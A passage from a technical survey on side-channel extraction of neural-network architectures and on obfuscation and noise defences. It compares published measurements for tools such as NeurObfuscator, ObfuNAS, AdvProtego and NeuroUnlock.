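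*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* reports much larger increases in running time. It presents KeyObf, a tool that extends DynaMO by splitting each compensating factor between the model and an encrypted file that only a licensed user can open. In tests with six image classifiers, average running time was 209 milliseconds without protection, 335 with ModelObfuscator, 388 with DynaMO and 391 with KeyObf. DynaMO therefore increased running time by 86%, compared with 1 to 4% in its own study.

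The increase also varied between models. With KeyObf, MobileNetV2 took 21% longer, while ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 took more than twice as long. MobileNetV2 went from being the slowest of the six models to the third fastest. An attacker who matched each KeyObf running time to the nearest original time would identify only one of the six models. If these figures are typical, obfuscation changes resource use considerably, though an attacker with obfuscated reference models could still learn the new times.

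The two sets of measurements are hard to reconcile. The difference may partly be because the six models classify 32×32-pixel images, so each layer does little arithmetic and any fixed overhead per layer makes up a larger share of the total. Yet an unprotected ResNet-20 took 119 milliseconds on a workstation with a recent Xeon processor, more than twice as long as MobileNet took in the DynaMO study. This suggests that much of the measured time went to something other than the layers' calculations. A test that measured both tools on one machine, layer by layer, could show what took up that time.

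### What a trace might add

Peaks and totals don't capture the shape of the curve. Patwari and colleagues' classifier could use only that shape, because they rescaled each trace to run from 0 to 1. Obfuscation could change the shape even where the totals barely change.

Obfuscation may change how memory use rises while the model loads, a stage that probably gave the classifier much of its information in the Jetson experiments. An ordinary TFLite app loads the library and reads the weights from a separate file. Parameter encapsulation puts the weights inside the library, so memory use may no longer rise in two separate steps. The library also grows. It was 183 MB before obfuscation, and ModelObfuscator reports that it gained 19.6 MB for MobileNet and 126.1 MB for MiDaS. Operating systems often load only the parts of a library that a program uses, so the effect on memory use is difficult to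 predict without measuring it. A classifier trained on ordinary apps might fail on obfuscated ones, while one trained on obfuscated apps might benefit from the larger library.

During inference, extra layers should have little effect on coarse readings. On the phone, DynaMO's changes, including 20 extra layers, added an average of 0.9 milliseconds per input, or less than 0.05 milliseconds per extra layer. Patwari and colleagues' readings were about 1.6 milliseconds apart, so most of these layers would start and finish between two readings.

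The extra layers matter more to an attacker who can measure each operator separately. With the 30 extra layers used in the DynaMO study's tests against program analysis, MobileNet's 31 operators become 61. An attacker who recorded every one correctly would have to delete 30 to recover the original, which gives a layer error rate (LER) of 30/31, or 0.97, without any misreading. This score may overstate DynaMO's strength as a defence, because the extra layers are very short and their outputs are the same size as their inputs. An attacker could delete every step that fits this description, but might also delete a few real ones, such as a separate ReLU.

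### A tool that changes running time a hundredfold

Some newer obfuscation clearly doesn't leave resource use as it was. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, present FLOB, a tool for networks that a compiler has turned into standalone programs. Ordinary code obfuscators can disguise arithmetic on whole numbers by mixing it with operations on individual bits. For example:

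x + y = (x OR y) + (x AND y)

In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. OR gives 111 (7) and AND gives 001 (1), which add up to 8, the same as 5 + 3. FLOB's expressions are much longer. The method doesn't work directly on the fractional numbers in a neural network, because their bits are divided into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. FLOB therefore converts each number, which normally takes 64 bits, into a 2,240-bit whole number, calculates with that, and converts the result back. In 12,500 tests on each model, the obfuscated version gave exactly the same outputs as the original.

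This protects well against BTD, the decompiler also used to test NeuroShield. BTD could reconstruct only 4.51% of the functions. But the disguised models run much more slowly. When FLOB disguised all the fractional calculations, the seven test models took between 10 and 133 times as long to run, about 62 times on average. ResNet-18 would go from 16 milliseconds to at least 1.5 seconds. Disguising only a tenth of the calculations still made the models about 40 times slower on average. Memory use increased only slightly for most models.

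An attacker who had timed only the original could no longer identify such a model by running time alone. But the slowdown could also help an attacker, because each layer would run longer and produce more readings. At the rate of the Jetson experiments, the 23-millisecond convolution in the earlier example would produce about 14 readings, or about 1,400 if it ran 100 times slower. The memory curve might stretch but keep its shape, as it did when Patwari and colleagues switched off the board's high-performance mode. It could also stretch unevenly, since the slowdown depends on how many calculations in each layer FLOB disguises. Hu and colleagues report only total running time and memory, so their results don't show which would happen.

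### Side channels in recent obfuscation research

The obfuscation studies of 2025 and 2026 generally test whether an attacker can analyse the model's file or program. FLOB was tested against a decompiler and three tools that try to simplify disguised expressions. Hu and colleagues mention attacks that measure power use or intercept data travelling to a graphics card, but didn't try any. NeuroShield was also tested against decompilers, and KeyObf against file converters, a file parser, DLModelExplorer, an attempt to copy the model's behaviour and a search for the secret factors. None of these studies, nor those on ModelObfuscator and DynaMO, trained a classifier on RAM or CPU readings from obfuscated models.

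*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* explicitly excludes hardware side-channel attacks on the enclave. This fits its assumption that the owner adapted a public language model, so the architecture is already known and only the changed weights are secret. The attacker it considers starts by identifying the public model with existing fingerprinting methods. A RAM trace that reveals the model family therefore exposes little that such an owner needs to hide. It matters more to a developer who designed a new architecture or wants to hide which public model an app uses.

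Zhou and colleagues excluded side channels from the ModelObfuscator study, judging them less effective than extracting the model from the app. That was reasonable when the model file was easy to read, but obfuscation makes it hard to read, which gives an attacker more reason to try a side channel.

Surveys can make obfuscation seem to protect against more attacks than it has been tested on. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list ModelObfuscator and DynaMO as countermeasures against architecture extraction, without distinguishing extraction by program analysis from extraction by side channel. Huang and colleagues list both tools as defences against model stealing, and they count two side-channel attacks as model stealing. These are DeepCache and an attack that identifies the architecture of a model running on a phone from its power consumption, using a predictor trained on power traces of public models.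 They report no test of either attack on an obfuscated model.

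## Can a model be rewritten so that its traces mislead?

ModelObfuscator and DynaMO mainly change what an inspector finds in a model's file or in memory, but the device still does nearly the same work. Trace obfuscation changes that work so that someone who measures the running model infers the wrong architecture. The outputs must stay the same, and the extra work must be small enough that the model remains usable.

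In 2018, Hong and colleagues tried rewriting a model to mislead their own cache attack, which counts calls to the functions behind each kind of layer. They changed only the first three of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, adding layers at random places and splitting paths with shortcuts into several separate paths. The attack's errors rose from 2.9 to 29 out of 173, and the average running time rose by 34%, from 17.88 to 24.03 seconds.

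The attacker made errors in only four counts, finding about 65 convolutions instead of 53, 57 ReLUs instead of 49, 20 branch merges instead of 16, and 55 additions of constants instead of 50. Most of the extra calls probably did take place, because the altered network contains extra layers. The attacker may have read the altered network quite accurately and still scored badly, because the score compares the reading with the original network.

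A third more running time is a lot for disguising three blocks. Hong and colleagues also describe adding layers that preserve the data's dimensions but may change its values. NeurObfuscator, a tool Li and colleagues presented in 2021, deals with both problems.

### Eight changes

NeurObfuscator combines eight changes. The first four in the table are meant to disguise the layer sequence and the last four the layer dimensions.

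| Change | What the tool does | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Splits a layer into two or four smaller ones | The partial results combine into the original result |
| Deepening | Inserts a layer after an existing one | The new layer only copies its input |
| Skipping | Adds the output of an extra layer to existing values | All the extra layer's weights are zero, so it adds zero |
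| Selective fusion | Stops the compiler from merging certain steps | The same steps run one after another |
| Widening | Duplicates some of a layer's output channels | The next layer divides the original weight between the copies |
| Kernel widening | Surrounds a kernel with zeros, for example turning 1×1 into 3×3 | The added weights contribute nothing |
| Dummy addition | Adds an array of zeros to the output, once or several times | x + 0 = x |
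| Schedule modification | Cuts an operator's work into blocks of different sizes | The blocks still cover the same calculation |

If a channel's value is 6 and the next layer multiplies it by 4, the contribution is 24. If widening duplicates the channel and each copy gets a weight of 2, the contribution is still 6 × 2 + 6 × 2 = 24.

How the tool deepens a network depends on the function that follows the layer. The inserted 1×1 convolution gives each channel a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other channel, so it copies its input unchanged. If a ReLU follows both the original layer and the inserted one, the second ReLU has no effect, because the first has already removed the negative values. Running batch normalization, which rescales values, twice would change them again, so the tool inserts the new layer before that step.

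Schedule modification changes the compiled code but not the network. For one convolution, the compiler had split one dimension of the work into blocks using the factors 4, 8 and 4. The tool used 1, 8 and 16, which also multiply to 128. The new blocks used the cache differently and took a different amount of time. One of the three schedules that Li and colleagues tried this way sharply increased both running time and memory traffic.

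### Splitting a convolution in two

Branching can divide either a layer's outputs or its inputs. Suppose a layer has the inputs 2 and 3 and calculates two outputs:

first output = 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 14

second output = 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16

To divide the outputs, the tool uses one small layer to calculate 14 and another to calculate 16, then puts the results side by side. To divide the inputs, it uses one layer to process the 2, which gives 2 and 10, and another to process the 3, which gives 12 and 6. Adding the two pairs gives 14 and 16 again.

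The table applies both methods to the 3×3 convolution from 64 to 128 channels used in earlier examples.

| | Original layer | Each half, outputs divided | Each half, inputs divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 64 to 128 | 64 to 64 | 32 to 128 |
| Weights | 0.29 MB | 0.15 MB | 0.15 MB |
| Input | 0.8 MB | 0.8 MB | 0.4 MB |
| Output | 1.6 MB | 0.8 MB | 1.6 MB |
| Multiply-adds | 231 million | 116 million | 116 million |

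The total number of multiply-adds is unchanged, but an attacker who measures each operator now sees two smaller convolutions and a step that combines their results.

In the earlier four-step network (two convolutions, pooling and another convolution), splitting the first convolution into four adds three convolutions. An attacker who recognized every convolution would have to delete three to recover the original network, so the layer error rate (LER) would be 3/4, or 0.75. Li and colleagues don't count the combining step because they label only major operators such as convolutions and pooling.

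### Searching within a time budget

The tool has to select which changes to make to which layers, and even a small network allows far too many combinations to try them all. Li and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the best ones.

The search starts with 16 random sets of choices. For each set, the tool compiles the altered network, runs it, measures every operator and passes the measurements to the neural networks that Li and colleagues had trained as simulated attackers. Each candidate then receives a score:

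score = average LER ÷ (ε + ((T − (1 + B) × T₀) ÷ T₀)²)

T is the candidate's running time, T₀ is the original's, and B is the budget, such as 0.02 for 2% extra time. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The best half of the candidates become parents. Each new candidate takes the first part of its list of choices from one parent and the rest from another, and the tool then changes some choices at random. It discards the worst half and repeats the process. The scores settle after about 20 rounds.

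Because the formula squares the difference from the budget, it penalizes a network that is 1% faster than the budget as much as one that is 1% slower. The search therefore tends to use up the whole budget, even if a faster network would mislead the attackers almost as well.

### How far the attackers were misled

With 2% extra running time, the attackers' average LER for ResNet-18 was 2.44. Li and colleagues count 18 layers in this network, so that LER corresponds to 44 edits. The edit distance between two sequences can't exceed the length of the longer one, so the attackers must have inferred at least 44 layers on average. These attackers knew each operator's running time, memory traffic and cache use, and had made almost no errors on the unaltered network.

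Li and colleagues also measured what the sequence changes cost when applied to a single convolution:

| Change | Operators added | Extra time for that convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the outputs in two | One convolution, one combining step | 21–27% |
| Splitting the outputs in four | Three convolutions, one combining step | 38–49% |
| Preventing fusion | One ReLU, one batch normalization | 14–15% |
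| Deepening | One 1×1 convolution | 39–89% |
| Skipping | One convolution | 70–130% |

Branching and selective fusion raise the LER most for the overhead they add, and they produced the highest LERs when the search could use only one kind of change. Allowing more overhead helped less and less, because the search had already made the changes that added the least.

Given these overheads, it is hard to see how 44 edits could add only 2% to the running time. If all 18 layers took equally long, 2% of the total would be 36% of one layer's time, enough to split one layer in two but not in four. The search can pick layers that take much less time than average. But the attackers probably also inferred many layers that never ran, because they were trained only on ordinary networks. Training on obfuscated networks, as *NeuroUnlock* does, may eliminate this kind of error.

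For layer dimensions, Li and colleagues tested one convolution from VGG-19, again with 64 input and 128 output channels:

| Extra time for the layer | Input channels inferred | Output channels inferred | Dimension error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 128 | 0 |
| 1% | 177 | 91 | 2.05 |
| 2% | 207 | 93 | 2.51 |
| 5% | 225 | 92 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 176 | 319 | 3.24 |
| 20% | 141 | 413 | 3.43 |

The dimension error is the sum of the relative errors for inputs and outputs. Rounding the 2% result to the nearest power of two, as Gao and colleagues did in their processor-frequency attack, would still give the attacker the wrong dimensions, 256 and 64.

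Modifying the schedule was the most efficient single change, raising the error above 1 with 1% extra time. Widening the preceding layer by a quarter gave an error of 1.20 with 4% extra time, and enlarging that layer's kernel from 3×3 to 5×5 gave an error of 0.88 with 5%. Modifying the schedule leaves the number of channels unchanged, so it misleads the attacker only because the attacker has learned how the usual schedule behaves.

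### What RAM and CPU readings would show

Li and colleagues limited running time but not memory use, which some of the changes can raise considerably. In the four-step network, memory use excluding the weights peaks at 3.2 MB. If the tool splits the first convolution by its outputs, the peak stays at 3.2 MB, because the combining step needs 1.6 MB for the two halves together and 1.6 MB for the joined result. If the tool splits it by its inputs, the combining step adds two 1.6 MB arrays to make a third, which raises the peak to 4.8 MB unless the software writes the sum over one of the first two.

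The experiment also provides little evidence about an attacker who can read only system-wide usage, because the simulated attackers had exact readings for every operator. Li and colleagues expect the method to work on processors other than GPUs, but they didn't test any.

Like DynaMO's extra layers, many of the changes would barely affect total RAM and CPU use. Deepening a layer with 128 channels adds only 16,384 weights, or 0.07 MB, and the framework and the original weights would load much as before. A network could therefore look completely different to an attacker who measures operators and still be recognizable as a ResNet from its total RAM use.

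### When the disguise is a better network

Even when the LER is high, an attacker who wants a good architecture can train the design they infer from the trace, and it may work well. Li and colleagues left this possibility to future work, and *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) tested it.

An extreme example comes from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of 423,000 small image classifiers. The original network reached 77.2% accuracy. A disguised version, chosen to look as different as possible from the original, reached 93.02% when trained from scratch, so an attacker who copied it would get a much more accurate model than the owner's.

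ObfuNAS therefore searches for a disguised architecture that is hard to train. It uses seven changes, several of them similar to NeurObfuscator's. It can also replace average pooling with a convolution whose weights all equal 1 divided by the number of positions in the kernel, which calculates the same average. Another change adds a shortcut but multiplies the values passing through it by zero. Because the owner's network already has the right weights, these changes don't affect its outputs. An attacker without those weights has to train the harder architecture from scratch.

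The table compares the two tools on three networks from the collection, giving the accuracy of each original network and of its disguised version after training.

| Network | Original | ObfuNAS disguise | NeurObfuscator disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84.6% | 82.7% | 87.1% |
| Second | 89.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Third | 93.7% | 92.9% | 93.5% |

For the first network, NeurObfuscator's disguised version also needed 5.4 times as much arithmetic as the original, while ObfuNAS's needed no more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NeurObfuscator, because Zhou, Ren and Xu set no limit on extra arithmetic and left out its selective fusion and schedule modification. They left these out because ObfuNAS changes only the network's design.

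ObfuNAS's advantage is also small in absolute terms. The attacker loses at most 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, and on eight larger networks for ImageNet the disguises were about as accurate as the originals. Zhou, Ren and Xu attribute the ImageNet result to shortcuts in those networks, which make large designs easier to train. They argue that even 1% matters to people who search for new architectures. That may be true of a company competing for the best design, but an attacker who wants a working model could easily accept the loss. The researchers also recorded no traces and assumed that the attacker reads the disguised architecture perfectly.

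### Tools that alter memory traffic

Other tools disguise the traffic between a chip and its memory. DNNCloak combines fake memory accesses, partial encryption and heavy use of on-chip storage. *NeuroPlug* (2024), which presents a rival defence, compared DNNCloak with NeurObfuscator against an attack that reads memory addresses. On one measure of how much the traffic reveals, where lower is better, NeurObfuscator scored 0.658 and DNNCloak 0.038. On a correlation measure they hardly differed, at 0.96 and 0.92, while random traffic scored 0.21. *NeuroPlug* concludes that DNNCloak stops address-based attacks but that attackers can defeat it using timing or knowledge of how it works.

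*DNN-Alias* (2023) makes a network's layers resemble each other in memory traffic and running time, which removes the differences that a DeepSniffer attacker has learned.

### Is compiling a defence?

Compilers already change how a network runs, usually to make it faster. TVM's tuning tool, AutoTVM, tries many schedules for each operator on the actual hardware and keeps the fastest. Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Compilation as a Defense*, proposed using this tuning to confuse attackers. They compiled four networks with up to 500 tuning trials, ran DeepSniffer on traces from an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, and scored each predicted architecture from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match).

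After 500 trials, the score fell from 0.222 to 0.126 for YoloV4, an object detector, and from 0.168 to 0.101 for DenseNet-121. These are relative reductions of 43% and 40%, but the attack was already doing badly before any tuning, so they don't establish that tuning would stop a successful attack. The fourth network, the language model RoBERTa, provided no evidence because DeepSniffer couldn't profile its unfamiliar operators.

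Tuning took 83 GPU-hours for all the networks and trials together, but the owner needs to do it only once for each model and device, and the model then runs faster. Mindgard, the security company where one of the researchers works, suggests in its 2025 page *Compilation as defense* that owners recompile models periodically so that attackers have to keep retraining.

Li and colleagues had already looked for this kind of variation and not found it. They tuned one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials and got the same schedule each time, with nearly identical running time, memory reads and cache use. The tuning tool looks for the fastest solution, so this result is expected, and it led them to add schedule modification.

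The two findings are compatible. DeepSniffer was trained on ordinary library code and had not seen tuned code. But if tuning always ends with the same schedule, an attacker can run the same public compiler on the same kind of hardware and learn what the tuned code looks like. Recompiling would help only if the owner made the compiler produce a different schedule each time, and most other schedules would be slower.

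*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed that compilers can create a new leak. Compiled networks block Flush+Reload attacks because they share no library with the attacker's program. But the compiler splits each operator's work into blocks that fit in the cache, and the best split depends on the operator's dimensions. The inner loops of the resulting code produce a characteristic pattern of cache use, and the outer loops determine how often it repeats.

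The DeepCache attacker uses Prime+Probe to record both, then looks for the most similar entry in a database of known operators. Liu, Yuan and colleagues collected 372 operators from 30 image networks and kept the two target networks out of the training data. They tested two compilers, TVM and Glow, and two levels of cache, the small level-one cache that belongs to a single processor core and the much larger last-level cache that all cores share. The table shows the share of layer types and dimensions that the attack recovered.

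| | ResNet-18, TVM | VGG-16, TVM | ResNet-18, Glow | VGG-16, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types, level-one cache | 95.2% | 88.2% | 94.4% | 81.3% |
| Dimensions, level-one cache | 96.2% | 89.5% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| Types, last-level cache | 95.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions, last-level cache | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack doesn't reveal how the operators are connected, but an operator can only feed another whose input size matches its output size. This constraint reduced the possible arrangements from more than 10 million to 16 for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18.

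The attack scored lower on Glow's code when it used the level-one cache because Glow optimized that code less well. In one convolution, Glow's code ran through a loop 512 times and touched two new cache lines each time. The level-one cache has only 512 lines, so it was full halfway through the loop, and the attacker saw every part of it in use. TVM's code was better organized and easier to recognize. The last-level cache was too large to fill in this way, so the attacker could recognize Glow's operators there too.

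Liu, Yuan and colleagues suggest using this effect by adding code to each heavy calculation so that it also touches the parts of the cache it would otherwise leave alone, but they only sketch the idea. Ordinary tuning looks like a weaker defence, since it changes the link between a layer and its trace without removing it.

### Adding noise beside the model

Not everyone who runs a model can rewrite it. *AdvProtego* (Yan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general framework of the same name that leaves the model unchanged and runs a noise generator beside it. The noise alters the side-channel trace to fool the attacker's neural network, much as a slightly altered image can fool a classifier.

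The owner first records traces and trains a substitute for the attacker's network. AdvProtego uses this substitute to calculate which small additions to the trace would cause the largest errors. It looks for one pattern of noise that works across many traces, because two runs of the same model never produce exactly the same trace. It then converts the pattern into actions the hardware can perform. The noise generator calls certain library functions at chosen moments on a CPU, reads and writes small amounts of memory on a GPU, and switches on small circuits that draw power on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits.

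The owner can aim either to make the attacker's result as different from the real architecture as possible or, to address the problem that ObfuNAS raised, to steer the attacker towards a bad design. AdvProtego finds such a design by running an automatic architecture search with the reward reversed. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) had proposed the same two aims for power measurements alone.

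Yan, Chang and colleagues tested AdvProtego against three published attacks, one for each kind of hardware. For ImageNet classifiers, the LER was 1.37 against the cache attack on a CPU and 1.57 against the memory attack on a GPU, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 for two earlier noise methods. With the second aim, the designs the attacker recovered were about 10% less accurate than the originals on ImageNet, a much larger loss than ObfuNAS achieved. The loss was only 1.6% on the simple task of recognizing handwritten digits.

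The protected models' running times changed by less than 0.1% in either direction. In the same comparison, NeurObfuscator added 2% to running time but 53% to the amount of arithmetic. A GPU with spare capacity may do the extra arithmetic with little delay, but a phone's processor might not. AdvProtego adds no arithmetic to the model itself, although its noise generator needs some resources.

None of the three attacks reads total RAM use. Yan, Chang and colleagues limited the noise on the GPU to 1 kB of reads and writes, which would never show up in a tool that reports whole megabytes. Misleading such a tool would require reserving and releasing far more memory.

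The noise also has to work against attackers whose neural networks differ from the owner's substitute. In tests on the FPGA, it caused more errors than random noise for four other attacker networks. The noise was less effective when Yan, Chang and colleagues calculated it from a poorly trained substitute, reducing the attacker's accuracy by 4.1% instead of 10.3%.

Yan, Chang and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defence and try to clean up the trace. Three techniques that protect image classifiers from altered pictures didn't help these attackers much. Filtering helped more, lowering the LER on the GPU from 1.57 to between 0.89 and 1.23, depending on the filter. The researchers call this a marginal improvement, but the best filter removed over 40% of the errors. With an LER of 0.89, the recovered architecture is still far from usable. The researchers don't report a test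 in which the attacker trained on traces recorded with AdvProtego running.

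## Does trace obfuscation survive an attacker who knows the tool?

Li and colleagues tuned NeurObfuscator against simulated attackers trained only on ordinary networks. The high layer error rates (LERs) therefore apply to attackers who have never seen an obfuscated network. Real attackers could do better, because the tool's source code is public and they can use it to obfuscate their own networks, record the traces and learn what the tool does.

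Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and trains on defended models, often succeeds where earlier attackers failed. For example, TraintoDefend is a defence against attackers who calculate a model's weights from its answers. It makes the weights of different neurons similar, which mixes up the attacker's measurements. Existing attacks did not succeed within a 48-hour limit, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents a successful attack designed for this defence.

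### Translating the network back

*NeuroUnlock* describes an attack of the same name that learns to reverse NeurObfuscator's changes. The attacker has administrator rights on the machine with the victim's GPU, sees the network's inputs and outputs, and owns a copy of the tool. The attack has four steps:

1. Generate 5,000 random image networks, record their traces and train a "trace reader", a set of five neural networks that turns a trace into a layer sequence.
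2. Generate another 2,000 networks and obfuscate them.
3. Run the obfuscated networks, read their traces and pair each resulting sequence with the original one.
4. Train a translation model on these pairs.

The translation model, a type developed for human languages, treats a network as a sentence and each layer as a word, such as "convolution, 64 input channels, 128 output channels, 3×3 kernel, stride 1, padding 1". If NeurObfuscator splits this layer's output channels in half, the obfuscated sentence instead contains two convolutions, each with 64 input and 64 output channels. With enough examples, the model can learn to merge such pairs.

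The trace reader is trained only on ordinary networks, so it may misread obfuscated ones. The translation model can correct such mistakes if it is trained on the reader's output. The paper is unclear on whether it is, because the set-up section describes the sequences as coming from the networks' program files, which contain no reading errors.

The table gives the average LER before and after translation. It includes ReDLock, a defence that the same researchers propose, which picks its changes at random.

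| Defence | Networks | LER before | LER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 200 random | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| NeurObfuscator | Four standard | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | 200 random | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ReDLock | Four standard | 0.74 | 0.64 |

For a ten-layer network, the first row means two corrections instead of six. The attack did worse on the standard networks (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32), probably because they resemble the training examples less. An LER of 0.31 still means about six errors in a 20-layer network. The researchers also assumed that the attacker reads every layer's dimensions correctly, although they put the accuracy of existing methods at about 98%.

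### What the recovered network is worth

After training on CIFAR-10, the recovered version of VGG-11 came within 1.4% of the original's accuracy, which peaked at about 70%. The obfuscated version stayed near 10%, no better than guessing. In Zhou and colleagues' ObfuNAS study, by contrast, two of three networks obfuscated by NeurObfuscator were more accurate than the originals after training. Whether an attacker needs to undo the obfuscation seems to depend on the network.

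The researchers also used different substitute networks to design images that would fool the victim, a VGG-11:

| Substitute network | Share of images that fooled the victim |
|---|---|
| Original architecture | 98% |
| Obfuscated by NeurObfuscator | 0.3% |
| Recovered by NeuroUnlock | 75%, or 51.7% on average |
| Public ResNet-34 | 88% |
| Public Inception-V3 | 48% |
| Public GoogLeNet | 14% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 0.3% to 75%, but 51.7% is the fairer comparison because the figures for the other substitutes are averages. A public ResNet-34 did better than 75% without any side channel. The attacker can see the victim's outputs, so they could try all three public networks and keep the best. Recovering the architecture therefore gained the attacker little for this victim and this purpose.

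### Why NeurObfuscator did worse here

In these tests, NeurObfuscator was less effective than in its original study and increased running time by 37%. Li and colleagues had reported an LER of 2.44 for only 2% extra time.

The 2.44 figure was for ResNet-18 with 224×224-pixel images on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The NeuroUnlock tests used an older RTX 2080 Ti and 32×32-pixel images, for which the fixed overhead of an extra operator matters more. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also obfuscated the same four standard networks, at the same image size, with a 2% budget.

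The choice of changes probably matters too. *NeuroUnlock* describes branching, deepening and skipping but not selective fusion, which was one of the two changes that misled Li and colleagues' attackers most for the time they added. The time budget may also have been larger. *NeuroUnlock* doesn't state its budget, but *DNN-Alias*, a later paper from the same group, allowed NeurObfuscator 20% and 60% extra time in a comparison.

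NeuroUnlock therefore reversed weaker obfuscation than Li and colleagues had reported. The paper says the LER should be close to or above 1 for safety, and neither defence it tested reached that level even before translation. Nobody seems to have tested the translator on obfuscation that causes 44 errors in an 18-layer network. An attacker might first have to retrain the trace reader on obfuscated networks.

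### Picking changes at random

For each layer, ReDLock independently applies each of three changes with 50% probability: branching it, deepening it and adding a skipping layer. On average, one layer in eight gets no change and one in eight gets all three. ReDLock creates 20 versions of the network this way, tests an ordinary attack on each, and keeps the one with the highest LER.

The researchers argue that random choices leave no pattern to learn. Translation was indeed much less effective, lowering the LER on random networks from 0.74 to 0.60. The recovered VGG-11 fooled the victim with 40% of images on average, compared with 51.7% for NeurObfuscator. But ReDLock roughly doubled the running time. It ignores running time when choosing a version, so it can make more changes, which are harder to undo. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of randomness because the two tools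 didn't have the same time budget.

Random choices also don't hide what the changes look like. A ten-layer network has 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of these choices. But the inserted layers are visible in the trace, so the attacker only needs to tell them from real ones, not guess the combination.

For example, suppose that 5% of the convolutions in ordinary networks already have a 1×1 convolution after them like the one that deepening adds, and that the tool adds one after half of all convolutions. When the attacker sees a single layer of this kind, there are two possible explanations:

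- real layer, none added: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025
- no real layer, one added: 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

Deleting the layer is correct 95% of the time (0.475 ÷ 0.5), even though the tool's choices were random. Obfuscation is hard to reverse when its changes resemble ones that designers often make themselves. The LER of 0.60 may thus reflect the limits of this translator, or of a trace reader that was not trained on obfuscated networks.

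An attacker might not need to reverse ReDLock's changes, because the disguised VGG-11 could still be trained, though more slowly than the original.

### Random once, or random at every run

NeurObfuscator and ReDLock make their random choices when they build the model, so every run executes the same altered network. Recording more runs gives the attacker a clearer view of that network, but doesn't show which parts are original.

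Other proposals make new random choices at every run. Hong and colleagues suggested splitting a network into several paths and picking among them at random each time. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) proposed shuffling the order of a layer's multiplications at every classification. *InferNet* (2023) recommends varying dummy work on a GPU between runs, because attackers could otherwise compare runs and filter it out.

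*NeuroPlug* points out the weakness of this approach, which is that an attacker can average over many runs. If X is the true value and N the random addition, each run shows X + N. After n runs:

average reading ≈ X + average of N, with a typical error of (spread of N) ÷ √n

Suppose a layer needs 1.2 MB and the defence adds a random amount between 0 and 1 MB on each run. Over 100 runs, the readings average about 1.7 MB, with a typical error of 0.03 MB. An attacker who knows the tool subtracts the average addition of 0.5 MB and gets 1.2 MB. An attacker who doesn't know the tool can take the smallest reading, which will be close to 1.2 MB.

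The added noise can even help an attacker whose tool rounds down to whole megabytes. Without noise, the tool always shows 1 MB for this layer. With noise, it shows 1 MB in 80% of runs and 2 MB in 20%, for an average of 1.2 MB.

An attacker who can align several runs can also filter out fake layers that change from run to run, by keeping only the layers that appear in every run. If each fake layer has an independent 50% chance of appearing in a run, the chance that a particular one appears in all of ten runs is about one in a thousand. This comparison would not remove a fake layer that the tool inserts in every run.

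Shuffling is harder to average away because it changes when each calculation happens. But it leaves total work and memory use unchanged, so it would do little against someone reading RAM and CPU totals. It can also slow the program down. ShuffleV, a processor design that shuffles instructions and inserts dummy ones, increased running time by 13.7 to 41.8%, according to *PermuteV* (2025).

*NeuroPlug* reports breaking NeurObfuscator, ObfuNAS and DNNCloak by combining averages, known constants in the defences, and typical layer sizes. The attack took at most 60,000 runs, or an estimated eight to ten hours on a real chip. A camera that classifies ten images a second would complete that many runs in under two hours. The attacker could read memory addresses, and the experiments used a simulated chip.

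The argument applies less well to NeurObfuscator than to random noise. Averaging can't remove changes that are the same in every run, so *NeuroPlug* assumes the attacker learns a fixed constant built into the defence, for example from an insider. NeurObfuscator chooses its changes separately for each network, so it may have no such constant to leak.

*NeuroPlug* recommends combining both kinds of randomness. Its defence adds a secret amount tied to the model's key and noise that changes from run to run. An attacker can average out the noise but not the secret amount, which the owner can replace along with the key. The defence also compresses the data, so the attacker has to guess how much each layer's data shrank.

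### Later tests

*DNN-Alias* reports the best result against NeuroUnlock. Its method makes layers resemble each other, and the average LER after translation was 0.9 (the introduction gives 1.1), compared with 0.31 for NeurObfuscator. But the paper doesn't state that the researchers retrained the translator on networks disguised by DNN-Alias, and it doesn't list the tool among the attacker's resources.

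Other figures in the paper suggest that retraining could help the attacker a great deal. The disguised networks differed from the originals by an average LER of only 0.1, while the trace reader's LER was 1.8, so nearly all the protection came from the reader's mistakes. A reader trained on DNN-Alias traces might make far fewer, unless the layers had become indistinguishable. In the paper's example, the standard deviation of the layers' running times fell by only 32%, so considerable differences remained. Images designed with the translated network also fooled the victim 51% of the time, about as often as with NeurObfuscator.

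*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) provides a clearer adaptive test on a related problem, in which attackers use power measurements to work out what kind of image a network is processing. The defence replaces each pixel value with one whose binary form contains a different number of ones, which changes the power draw. Etim et al. retrained five attacker networks on simulated measurements of defended images.

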